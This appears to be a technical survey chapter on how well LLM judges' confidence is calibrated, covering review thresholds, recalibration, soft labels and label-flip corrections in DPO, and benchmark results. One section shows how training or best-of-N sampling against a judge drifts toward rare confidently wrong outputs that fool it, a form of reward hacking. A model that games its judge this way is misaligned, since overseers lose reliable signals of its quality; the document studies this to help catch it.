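With $r = 0.95$, $c = 1$ and $L = 10$, the threshold is 0.85. If the review cost $c$ rises to 5, the threshold falls to 0.45. A judge's confidence in its choice between two answers is always at least 0.5, so no case would go to review.

Now suppose the judge reports 0.9 on a group of cases but is right on only 75% of them. The system accepts these verdicts because 0.9 is above 0.85, and loses 2.5 per case on average. Escalating them would have reduced the average loss to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. When the reported confidence and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the avoidable loss is $L$ times the distance from the true rate to the threshold, here 10 × 0.10 = 1.0. When they fall on the same side,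 it is zero. A judge that reports 0.99 and is right 86% of the time is badly overconfident, but this adds no loss here because accepting is still the better choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes the same point about Chow's rule, a 1970 precursor of this threshold. With a cutoff of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

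### When the reviewer's accuracy varies

The reviewer's accuracy is rarely the same for every case. Suppose the reviewer is a mathematician and a wrong verdict costs 10 times as much as a review. On a proof, the judge has an 80% chance of being right and the mathematician has a 95% chance, so review saves 1.5 times its cost on average. On a question of tax law, the judge's chance is 60% and the mathematician's is 65%, so review saves only half its cost on average. The proof should go to review and the tax question shouldn't, although the judge is less confident about the tax question.

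Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule escalates a case whenever the reviewer's accuracy on it exceeds the judge's by more than the cost of escalating (with $L$ set to 1). The judge's confidence alone is enough to apply this rule if the reviewer's advantage shrinks as the judge's confidence rises, which can happen, for instance, when the reviewer is equally accurate on every case.

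In a test with image classifiers, the second model in one cascade had trained on every dog picture but only a small fraction of the other pictures. Escalating based on the first model's confidence sent the second model many pictures that weren't of dogs, which lowered accuracy. A rule that compared both models' confidence did much better, but it had to run the second model on every case, which removes the computational savings a cascade is meant to provide. A small network that predicted the benefit of escalation from the first model's output alone also helped, although it could overfit when that benefit was hard to predict. When the second model performed well on all kinds of pictures, using the first model's confidence worked about as well as the other methods.

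Label noise causes a different failure. When Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to some classes, the smaller model's low confidence sent those cases to the larger model, which could not beat chance on them either. Escalating a preference pair on which people split evenly wastes a review in the same way.

### What recalibration changes

A strictly increasing recalibration keeps the ranking, so it doesn't change which 200 of 1,000 verdicts are the least confident. It therefore doesn't help a team that can review only 200 verdicts choose which ones to review. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) extends this to maps that are flat in places: any threshold on the new scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the old ones, and AUROC stays the same apart from ties. Ties can matter in practice because isotonic regression, a common recalibration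 method, often gives a whole range of scores one value, which loses the order within that range.

Recalibration does matter when a threshold is derived from costs, as with 0.85 above, or when the error rate must stay below a promised limit. Accepting only verdicts with confidence of 0.95 or higher keeps the error rate at or below 5% only if those confidences are accurate, and a guarantee based on a finite sample needs some extra margin.

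For cost-based thresholds, Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating, provided accuracy rises with confidence. If verdicts at 0.95 are right 85% of the time, a team that needs 85% accuracy can leave the scores alone and set the threshold at 0.95. Finding that threshold takes the same labelled cases as recalibrating. Moving a threshold can't replace recalibration when confidence is used as a training weight, because the confidence value itself enters the loss.

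Neither method helps when a judge gives the same confidence to cases that differ. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado split the expected Brier score into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[(q-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(q-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ is the share of right verdicts among those with the same confidence, and $Q$ is the probability of a right verdict given everything observable about the case. If a judge always reports 0.8 and is right on 95% of the easy half of its cases and 65% of the hard half, it is perfectly calibrated, so the first term is zero. The grouping loss is 0.0225 and the irreducible part is 0.1375.

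With the threshold at 0.85, every case goes to review at an average loss of 1.5. If the judge's scores separated the two groups, the system would accept the easy cases at a loss of 0.5 and escalate the hard ones at 1.5, for an average of 1.0. Recalibration can't recover that difference. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that an invertible recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

Reducing the grouping loss requires new information, such as a second judge's votes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves that adding even a weak judge's votes can't worsen the best achievable calibrated score. If errors are independent, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, once we know to reverse its votes. In Li's tests on labelled benchmarks, calibrating all 174 reward models together gave a log loss of 0.006 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.013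 for the five most accurate.

The average of several judges' calibrated confidences is generally not calibrated. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right beforehand, and two calibrated judges with independent errors each report 0.8 for A. The odds for A are then 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%, while the average is 80%. If the second judge instead repeats the first one's errors, 80% is correct. Finding out which case is closer to the truth for a given panel requires labelled cases.

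### Soft labels and the reward margin

A soft label of $q$ trains the reward gap, or margin, towards $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. With $m$ for the margin (in DPO, the quantity inside $\sigma$), the loss and its slope are

$$\ell_q(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \frac{d\ell_q}{dm} = \sigma(m) - q.$$

Training moves the margin $m$ toward the value at which $\sigma(m)$ equals the label $q$. That value is 4.6 for $q = 0.99$ and 1.1 for $q = 0.75$.

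In DPO, these margins imply large changes to the model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.1 multiplies the odds of one response over the other by about 59,000 relative to the starting model, and a margin of 4.6 multiplies them by about $10^{20}$. With a hard label ($q = 1$), no finite margin minimizes the loss. This fits the finding in *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* that DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and grow towards infinity, sometimes while the probability of the preferred response falls to zero.

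An overconfident label can be worse than an uninformative one. If people prefer the first response 75% of the time, a margin of 4.6, which implies 99%, gives an average log loss of 1.16 on their choices. The correct margin gives 0.56, and an uninformative label of 0.5 gives 0.69.

The damage also depends on how the judge's errors are spread, since a network learns from many similar pairs at once. Suppose people prefer the more detailed response in 75 of 100 pairs that look alike to the network. One judge picks the detailed response in all 100 with 0.99 confidence, and the network learns a margin of 4.6. A second judge, with the same confidence, picks the detailed response in a random 75 pairs and the shorter one in the other 25. Its average label for the detailed response is 0.745, so the network learns a margin of 1.07, which is almost exactly right. The second judge is less accurate (about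 62%, against 75% for the first), but its errors largely cancel, while the first judge's errors all favor the detailed response.

### Correcting for flipped labels

Developers can also correct the loss for a known rate of wrong labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$, below one half, of being flipped. With $\ell(w,l)$ for the DPO loss on the label as given and $\ell(l,w)$ for the loss on the reversed label, their corrected loss is

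$$\hat\ell_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why it works, let $a$ be the loss for the true order and $b$ the loss for the reverse. Leaving out the denominator, a correct label contributes $(1-\varepsilon)a - \varepsilon b$ and a flipped one contributes $(1-\varepsilon)b - \varepsilon a$. Weighting these by their probabilities, $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and adding them cancels the terms in $b$ and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)a$. Dividing by the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$, gives $a$, the loss on clean labels.

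Correcting for flipped labels takes more data. Chowdhury and colleagues' error bound implies that, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, matching clean labels takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many noisy ones. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

The corrected loss was tested on completing film reviews with a positive sentiment, using 10,000 preference pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 training steps, it reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels. Plain DPO reached 0.88, and conservative DPO, which gives every label the same soft value of $1-\varepsilon$, reached 0.83. Conservative DPO may do worse because it softens labels that the flips have already weakened on average. When one kind of response is always better, a 40% flip rate lowers its average label from 1 to 0.6, and softening each label to 0.6 or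 0.4 lowers the average further to 0.52.

The corrected loss goes wrong when the flip rate differs between pairs. If a pair's actual rate is $e$, its average loss is

$$\frac{(1-e-\varepsilon)\,a + (e-\varepsilon)\,b}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The terms in $b$ cancel only when $e = \varepsilon$. Suppose half the pairs have clean labels, the other half have a 40% flip rate, and the developer sets $\varepsilon$ to the overall rate of 20%. The clean pairs then have an average loss of $1.33a - 0.33b$, which keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin without limit. The noisy pairs have an average loss of $0.67a + 0.33b$, which is smallest at a margin of 0.69. If the network cannot distinguish the two kinds of pairs, the two errors cancel. If it can, for example because the noisy pairs are mostly long technical answers, it learns too little from the noisy pairs and too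 much from the rest.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$ and minimise $-\log[(1-\varepsilon_x)p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the label as given. A pair with $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$ has no effect on training, and a pair above 0.5 pushes the model towards the opposite label. They flipped labels according to features of each pair and trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on the result. With 40% of the labels flipped in the UltraFeedback dataset, plain DPO ranked 51.9% of clean test pairs correctly, the corrected loss with a single $\varepsilon$ for all pairs ranked 47.7%, and their method ranked 70.8%. The test favoured their method, because the method estimated flip rates with the same type of formula that had produced the flips. Its advantage was smaller for generated text, which beat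 the starting model's text 69.8% of the time, against 64.4% for plain DPO.

A calibrated judge could supply these flip rates directly, because $1-q$ is the probability that its label is wrong. If the judge were overconfident, the rates would be too low, and the correction would be too weak for the labels that need it most.

Flipped labels can't always be detected from the labels themselves, because a single flipped label looks the same as an honest minority vote. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a pair with one label, a known true margin $d$ and an even chance that the label was flipped. Even the best possible test for a flip is then wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. This is 1% at a margin of 4.6 but 25% at 1.1, where a quarter of people would honestly have chosen the other response.

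### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose a developer keeps 600 preference labels that a judge marked with 0.95 confidence. About 30 are wrong if the judge is calibrated, but about 120 are wrong if only 80% of such labels are correct. If the developer's rule was to keep the 600 most confident labels, they would have kept the same ones after recalibration, but they would have known how many errors to expect. If the rule was to keep the error rate at 5%, they would have kept fewer labels, or none, with a calibrated judge.

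The sample-size formula implies that a label with flip rate $\varepsilon$ is worth roughly $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean labels, so the 600 labels are worth about 486 clean labels at a 5% error rate and 216 at 20%. The formula also helps show when it is safe to discard labels. If the developer drops 400 labels that are right 60% of the time, the loss is equivalent to about 16 clean labels. If the judge was underconfident and those labels were right 80% of the time, the loss is equivalent to about 144.

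### Why calibration does not travel

A change in the share of right answers is enough to break a judge's calibration. For example, suppose a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones grades 1,000 answers from an easier and a harder set of problems.

| | 10% of answers right | 1% of answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Wrong answers passed | 9 of 900 | 9.9 of 990 |
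| Share of passes that are right | 91% | 48% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.90/0.01 = 90. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, while starting odds of 1 to 99 become slightly worse than even. A confidence of 0.91 fitted on a set with the first starting odds is therefore far too high on a set with the second.

If only the share of right answers changes, we can recalibrate by estimating the new share from a few labelled answers and shifting every confidence by the same amount in log-odds, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But harder problems usually also change how often the judge passes right and wrong answers, and then the ranking can get worse. Jitkrittum and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained image classifiers mostly on some classes and tested them on all classes equally. The more lopsided the training data, the more confidence-based escalation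 fell behind rules that also predicted how accurate the larger model would be.

### Why training finds the judge's confident errors

Training against a judge changes the cases it scores in a more harmful way. As in the derivation of DPO, each output's probability under the ideal trained model is its starting probability times $e^{s/\beta}$, rescaled, where $s$ is the judge's score. For a given prompt, the probabilities of outputs with the same score change by the same factor. If the judge were exactly calibrated on the starting model's outputs for that prompt, the share of right outputs at each score would stay the same, so the judge would remain calibrated.

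Real checks never establish calibration that exact. Suppose the starting model's outputs for a prompt fall into three groups:

| Share of outputs | Judge's score | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| 89.99% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0% |

The last group might be answers with a confident but empty argument that fools the judge. This group adds only 0.0001 to the expected calibration error, and nine times out of ten a random sample of 1,000 outputs would include no such answer. As the penalty $\beta$ gets weaker, the ideal trained model changes as follows.

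| Penalty $\beta$ | Average judge score | Outputs actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.18 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 26% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 10% |

At first, the score and the accuracy rise together, and the judge looks excellent. With a weaker penalty, the score keeps rising but accuracy falls sharply, because the 0.99 group grows from one in 10,000 outputs to about nine in ten. Without that group, accuracy would have levelled off at 90%.

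The same thing can happen without training if a system samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 100 samples, there is a 1% chance that the set includes one of the bad outputs, which the system then keeps. With 10,000 samples, the chance is 63%.

A real training run doesn't reach the ideal solution, and experiments are needed to find out how fast it moves towards such errors. It can also do worse than the table suggests, because once a few bad outputs have earned high rewards, the network can generalise from them and produce variants that the starting model would almost never have written and on which nobody has tested the judge.

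Radharapu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to uncertain verdicts to guard against reward hacking, but this wouldn't remove these errors, since the judge is most confident about these outputs. Labelling a fresh sample from the model being trained is more likely to catch them. At $\beta = 0.01$, based on the judge's scores, we would expect about two errors in 100 outputs, but a person checking those outputs would find about 90.

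## How well calibrated judges are on labelled benchmarks

On benchmarks with known answers, most LLM judges report far more confidence than their accuracy supports. Tian and colleagues tested fourteen models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error, and the judge must pick the correct one. They recorded each model's stated confidence, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed with the majority and, for eight models, the probability of the verdict token. The table gives ECE in percentage points for nine of the fourteen models, with accuracy from the run that asked for a stated confidence.

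| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability | Accuracy plus stated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 | 13 | – | 89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 12 | 7 | 7 | 89 |
| o3-mini | 74% | 16 | 18 | – | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | 35 | – | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 35 | 34 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 36 | 48 | 51 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 | 47 | 45 | 89 |
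| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 47 | 54 | 54 | 89 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 | 69 | 65 | 95 |

Accuracy plus ECE equals a judge's average confidence if the judge is overconfident in every bin, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average. The sum lies between 82 and 95 for thirteen of the fourteen judges (it is 70 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), while their accuracies run from 20% to 77%. Judges therefore seem to state similar confidence however accurate they are, and ECE on this benchmark largely measures how often the judge is wrong.

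GPT-4o had an ECE of 39 points. Its average confidence of about 89% implies about 11 errors in 100 verdicts, but it made 50, the same as expected from tossing a coin. Its Brier score was 0.40. A judge that reported 0.5 for every verdict would score 0.25 whatever its accuracy, and ten of the fourteen judges scored worse than that.

Sampling ten times usually gave worse calibration than stated confidence, with a higher ECE for nine of the fourteen judges. Token probabilities also had a higher ECE than stated confidence for six of eight. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) likewise found token probabilities less well calibrated than stated ones on 490 pairs. Where the token probability for answer A averaged 0.98, A won only 61% of the time, and where it averaged 0.03, A still won 31%. Stated probabilities were much closer to the actual win rates at the extremes,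 with averages of 0.88 and 0.17 where A won 76% and 12% of the time. Stated probabilities were little use in the middle of the scale, where A won 53% of pairs at an average of 0.43 and 46% at 0.69.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

JudgeBench is hard by design, and that alone raises the ECE of any judge whose confidence stays near 90%. The scoring may raise it further. Guessing on a two-way choice gives 50% accuracy, but Tian and colleagues report accuracies of 42% for Llama-3.3-70B, 27% for GPT-4.1-nano and 20% for Mistral-Nemo. They do not explain why. Subtle errors could fool a weak judge more than half the time, but counting unreadable verdicts as wrong could also push accuracy below 50%. Li reports accuracies between 54% and 84% for the 32 judges whose verdicts come with JudgeBench.

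The prompt probably contributed too. It asked which output was better, not which was correct, and its answer format put the verdict and confidence before the explanation, so a model without a separate reasoning stage had to commit to both before working through the problem. Radharapu and colleagues told their judges to reason first and express any uncertainty in words. On 620 JudgeBench pairs, their 70-billion-parameter Llama judge was right 64% of the time and had an ECE of 14.5 points, compared with 47 for the Llama judge in the table. If the judge in the table had been right 64% of the time with the same confidence, its ECE would have been about 25, so lower confidence accounts for roughly the other ten points of the difference.

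Tian and colleagues argue that ECE overlooks the confident verdicts people actually act on, and propose a measure they call the TH-Score. It covers only verdicts with confidence within ten points of either end of the scale:

$$\text{TH-Score} = \big(e^{\,\text{accuracy} - 0.5} - 1\big) \times \text{percentage of cases covered}.$$

The score is zero if half of those verdicts are right, and it rises with their accuracy and their number. GPT-4.1 put 38% of its verdicts in this range and was right on 83% of them, compared with 63% overall, so its confidence helped identify correct verdicts despite its ECE of 26. Mistral-Nemo put 89% of its verdicts there and was right on 20%. The score suits someone who plans to accept confident verdicts unchecked, but it doesn't measure calibration. Two judges with the same number of verdicts in this range and 92% accuracy on them get the same score, even if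 one reports 92% confidence and the other 99%. The published scores are also half of what the formula gives, so they can be compared only with one another.

Tian and colleagues' remedy is a "fuser", a model that reads the panel's verdicts, confidences and explanations before giving its own verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 12 points to 6. A majority vote of the panel reached 80% accuracy with an ECE of 11 points, and weighting the votes by confidence and entropy improved these to 82% and 8 points. The Qwen fuser overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12. GPT-4o overruled it correctly on 6 and wrongly on 112, which left it back at 50% accuracy with an ECE of 44 points. Only two of the twelve fusers had a lower ECE than the weighted vote. Because they compared all twelve on the same 350 pairs, the best result probably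 overstates what a fuser chosen in advance would achieve.

### Training a probe

Radharapu and colleagues leave the judge as it is and learn the confidence from its internal state:

1. The judge reads a question and two answers, reasons in writing and gives a verdict.
2. At the last token, the researchers record the vector of activations $h$ in one of the model's middle layers, such as layer 32 of the 70B Llama. Middle layers gave the best results.
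3. The benchmark's label supplies $y$, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong.
4. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ in $c = w \cdot h + b$ to minimise the Brier loss, the average of $(c - y)^2$, over 4,000 judged pairs.
5. For a new verdict, the probe computes $c$, cuts it off at 0 and 1, and returns it as the confidence.

Half of the 4,000 pairs came from PPE Correctness, which has questions in mathematics, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction following. The other half came from PPE Preference, which has human votes on prompts from the LM Arena website. Testing used the rest of both sets, plus JudgeBench and RewardBench, which were not used to train the probe. RewardBench covers chat preferences, safety, coding and reasoning. The table gives ECE for two of the judges.

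| Benchmark | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, ten samples | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, ten samples | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE Preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

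The probe was the best method for both judges on both correctness sets. Qwen's stated confidence was much worse for preferences than for correctness, but its ten-sample vote was better, and slightly better than the probe. Llama did not show this pattern. Samples from Llama models agree too often for the models' accuracy, while samples from Qwen models agree too rarely. On the mathematics part of PPE, for example, Qwen was right 96% of the time, but its ten-sample vote had an ECE of 0.290.

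On RewardBench the order reversed, and stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe for both judges. The two judges were right 89% and 94% of the time there, against 64% and 80% on JudgeBench. Judges that habitually report about 90% confidence look well calibrated on a test that easy, while the probe, which was trained on harder pairs, was too cautious. A comparison of loss functions for the Llama probe suggests the same explanation. Training on cross-entropy gave an ECE of 0.218 on JudgeBench and 0.065 on RewardBench, while training on the Brier loss gave 0.062 and 0.120. Both losses are proper scoring rules, so the choice of rule can't explain the difference. The likelier reason is that the cross-entropy probe was more confident, which improves calibration on an easy benchmark.

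An average over a whole benchmark hides the same effect. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had an ECE of 0.012 for stated confidence on the mathematics part of PPE Correctness, where it was right 95% of the time. On the coding part, where it was right 53% of the time, its ECE was 0.365. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a measure that reveals such differences. The measure sorts each group's verdicts by confidence, keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence, and takes the range of that total. It then divides the range by the variation that chance would produce in a perfectly calibrated judge, and reports the result for the worst group. A team that uses one judge for both mathematics and code would learn more from that figure than from an overall ECE.

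### Well calibrated and still poor at finding errors

The probe's low ECE is weak evidence that it can identify wrong verdicts. An appendix to the paper gives the AUROC on JudgeBench.

| Judge | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| Llama 70B | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.645 | 0.620 |

For Llama 70B, the probe cut ECE by almost half but left the ranking unchanged. This can happen because the probe is fitted by minimising the Brier loss. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to the constant $b$ is zero, so the average of $c$ over the training pairs equals the share of right verdicts. This removes the average overconfidence even if $h$ contains no information about which verdicts are wrong.

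Llama 70B's confidence, with an AUROC of 0.58 on JudgeBench, is only slightly better than chance for choosing which verdicts to review. If confidence is normally distributed with equal variance for right and wrong verdicts, reviewing the least confident fifth of its verdicts would catch about 25% of its errors, compared with 20% for a random fifth. At Qwen's AUROC of 0.71, the same approach would catch about 40%. Recalibrated confidence from either judge would still give an accurate estimate of how many errors remain, provided the new cases resemble those used for recalibration.

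### Calibrating a large panel

Li combines panels of 38 to 174 judges in four steps. The first turns the votes into a single probability by giving each judge a weight based on its record. A judge that was right on $c$ of $n$ labelled pairs gets the weight

$$\ln\frac{c+1}{n-c+1},$$

which is 0.83 for a judge right on 70 of 100 pairs and −0.83 for one right on 30, so the weak judge's votes count in reverse. The second step corrects the combined score for an overall shift or exaggeration. The third applies beta calibration, a three-parameter curve that can treat confident "A" and confident "B" scores differently. The optional fourth step, conformal prediction, outputs a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a promised rate, such as 90%.

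Before calibration, dropping the weak judges helped. On JudgeBench, the five most accurate judges were right on 79% of pairs with a log loss of 0.59, while all 38 together were right on 74% with a log loss of 1.22. The full panel was badly overconfident because it added up correlated votes as if they were independent. After calibration, the full panel did better, at 0.016 against 0.019 for the top five, and it also won on RewardBench 2. Li attributes this to weak judges tending to disagree with the others on difficult pairs, which lets a calibrated system lower its confidence there. Keeping one judge from each of nine model families on JudgeBench gave 0.0185, so related judges did not account for the whole benefit.

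But these losses are suspiciously small. The full panel's 0.006 on RewardBench 2 means giving the right answer a probability of about 99.4%, although the uncalibrated panel is right on only 84% of the pairs. In one of Li's tests on JudgeBench, beta calibration raised accuracy from 74% to 99.9%, and in another it raised a plain majority vote from 70% to 100%. Rescaling a single score can correct that many verdicts only if a different cut-off separates the two kinds of pairs almost perfectly, or if nearly all the correct answers carry the same label in the data. The second explanation is much more likely, and if it's right, a constant prediction would do as well as the panel, and the gap between the full panel and the top five may reflect how quickly each version learned the constant. This doesn't affect Li's proof that extra votes can't worsen the best achievable score, but it makes the benchmark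 results weak evidence for how much those votes help.

Li also reports a null result from weighting comparisons in six datasets of human preferences, including MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback. The weights were based on outside signs of reliability, such as the language of the conversation, the rater's fatigue or English proficiency, the number of reviews, and agreement among judges. On four datasets, the best of these signs changed the log loss by no more than 0.0002, well inside the margin of 0.005 that Li had set for "no effect". On Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, the weighting made predictions worse. These results do not show that weighting preference labels by confidence is pointless, because the experiment did not test a judge's own calibrated confidence, and it measured prediction of preferences rather than the quality of a model trained on the weighted labels.

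### Longer reasoning and judge training

Reasoning models have the lowest ECEs in the JudgeBench table, mainly because they are right more often. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had accuracy 27 points higher and ECE 24 points lower than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family. The two models' average confidence differed by at most a few points.

It is less clear whether a given model becomes better calibrated when it reasons for longer, and the studies that vary reasoning length measure a model's confidence in its own answers, not in its verdicts on others' answers. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, while a model that could search for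 evidence was right 89.3% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on questions from a prediction market. The paper suggests that a long chain of reasoning can accumulate arguments for the model's first guess.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that going from low to high reasoning raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, but only on questions that the models got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence. A model that became more confident on all questions would have a higher ECE on this subset even if its overall calibration improved.

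Other results favor longer reasoning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tested models on tasks with many valid solutions. Models with long chains of reasoning became less confident as tasks got harder, while models with short chains stayed confident as they missed more solutions. In a preregistered study of eleven models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average and that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

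The results are consistent with each other if the benefit of longer reasoning depends on whether more thought can settle the question. Someone can check a proof or enumerate solutions by thinking longer, but can't work out what experts concluded in a report or how an event will turn out. If so, longer reasoning should help a judge of mathematics more than a judge of obscure facts, where search would help more than reasoning. None of these studies tested this on judges.

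Radharapu and colleagues tested the effect of training a model to be a judge directly, by comparing three models with their J1 versions, which are judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict. The figures are for stated confidence on JudgeBench.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55% → 55% | 0.188 → 0.263 | 0.468 → 0.535 |
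| Llama 70B | 64% → 67% | 0.145 → 0.155 | 0.580 → 0.620 |
| Qwen 32B | 80% → 78% | 0.107 → 0.113 | 0.692 → 0.689 |

In the table above, training improved the ranking for both Llama models but did not improve any model's calibration. On PPE Correctness, training lowered ECE from 0.131 to 0.074 for Llama 70B but raised it from 0.174 to 0.213 for Llama 8B. The trained Llama 8B had the lowest ECE of any judge on RewardBench, 0.007, and the highest in the table above. Its accuracy was 84% on RewardBench and 55% on the benchmark in the table, but its confidence barely changed between the two.

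### Newer judges and borrowed corrections

More recent models are still overconfident, although there is less evidence on them as judges. Afrin and Shihab asked thirteen judges for the probability that a single answer was correct, on 320 answers from eight kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. Eight small open models had an average Brier score of 0.414, an ECE of 0.393 and an AUROC of 0.611. Four larger ones averaged a Brier score of 0.299. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 0.5. Each judge had to reply within eight tokens and so could not reason in writing first, which means the results probably understate what the models could do.

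*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on formal proofs that a program can check. When filling gaps in proofs, many models were so overconfident that a simple confidence threshold was unreliable. Models also often wrote proofs with faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. A judge's verdict on a step, and its confidence in that verdict, may therefore depend on whether it sees the step alone or inside a long argument.

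Judgments of quality rarely have a right answer to compare with. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.4, review 898 conference papers. Most of the models reported confidence about 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than the human reviewers did. GPT-5.4 graded papers from one conference more harshly than people did, so high confidence doesn't come only from generous grading. The comparison can't show whether the models were overconfident or the human reviewers underconfident.

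A judge's poor raw confidence can be recalibrated on labelled cases, and Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction learned on one task works on another. They used Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the confidence on the log-odds scale. Across 448 transfers between tasks with the eight small judges, the transferred correction lowered the Brier score by 0.052 on average but worsened it in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted to only sixteen labelled answers from the new task lowered the score by 0.171 on average and worsened it in 9% of cases.

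A correction fitted on another task can do more harm to better judges. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another task raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted to sixteen labels from the target task lowered it by the same amount. Each transfer was tested on only 24 answers, so individual results are noisy, but the averages strongly support labelling a few cases from the target task before trusting any correction.

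### Wrong labels and unfamiliar outputs

Errors in a benchmark's labels affect confident verdicts most. If a judge is right with probability $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy is $a - e(2a-1)$. With 5% of the labels wrong, verdicts that are right 99% of the time appear to be right 94% of the time, while those that are right 60% of the time appear to be right 59% of the time. A perfectly calibrated judge would look overconfident by five points at the top of its scale, which is as large as some of the ECEs on RewardBench. Recalibrating on those labels would lower its confidence in its 99% verdicts to 94%. Proof checkers and unit tests reduce the problem, but many tasks have no such check. Afrin and Shihab, for example, marked a summary as correct when it shared enough wording with a reference summary, and they describe these labels as imperfect proxies.

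Each JudgeBench pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, but a model in training may produce two wrong answers to a hard problem. Neither "A" nor "B" is then a correct verdict, however the judge was calibrated. The model's answers also come from a different source than the benchmark's. When Afrin and Shihab replaced the model that wrote the answers, the correlation between two tasks' accuracy gap and the harm from using one task's correction on the other fell from 0.25 to 0.09, though the benefit of sixteen labels from the target task persisted.

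Benchmark size also limits how precisely a judge's error rate can be measured. Even if a judge got all 350 JudgeBench pairs right, with 99% confidence in each, its true error rate on such pairs could be as high as 0.9% (the upper end of a 95% interval). At that rate, a million judged outputs would include about 9,000 confident errors.

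## Routing doubtful cases to stronger judges and to people

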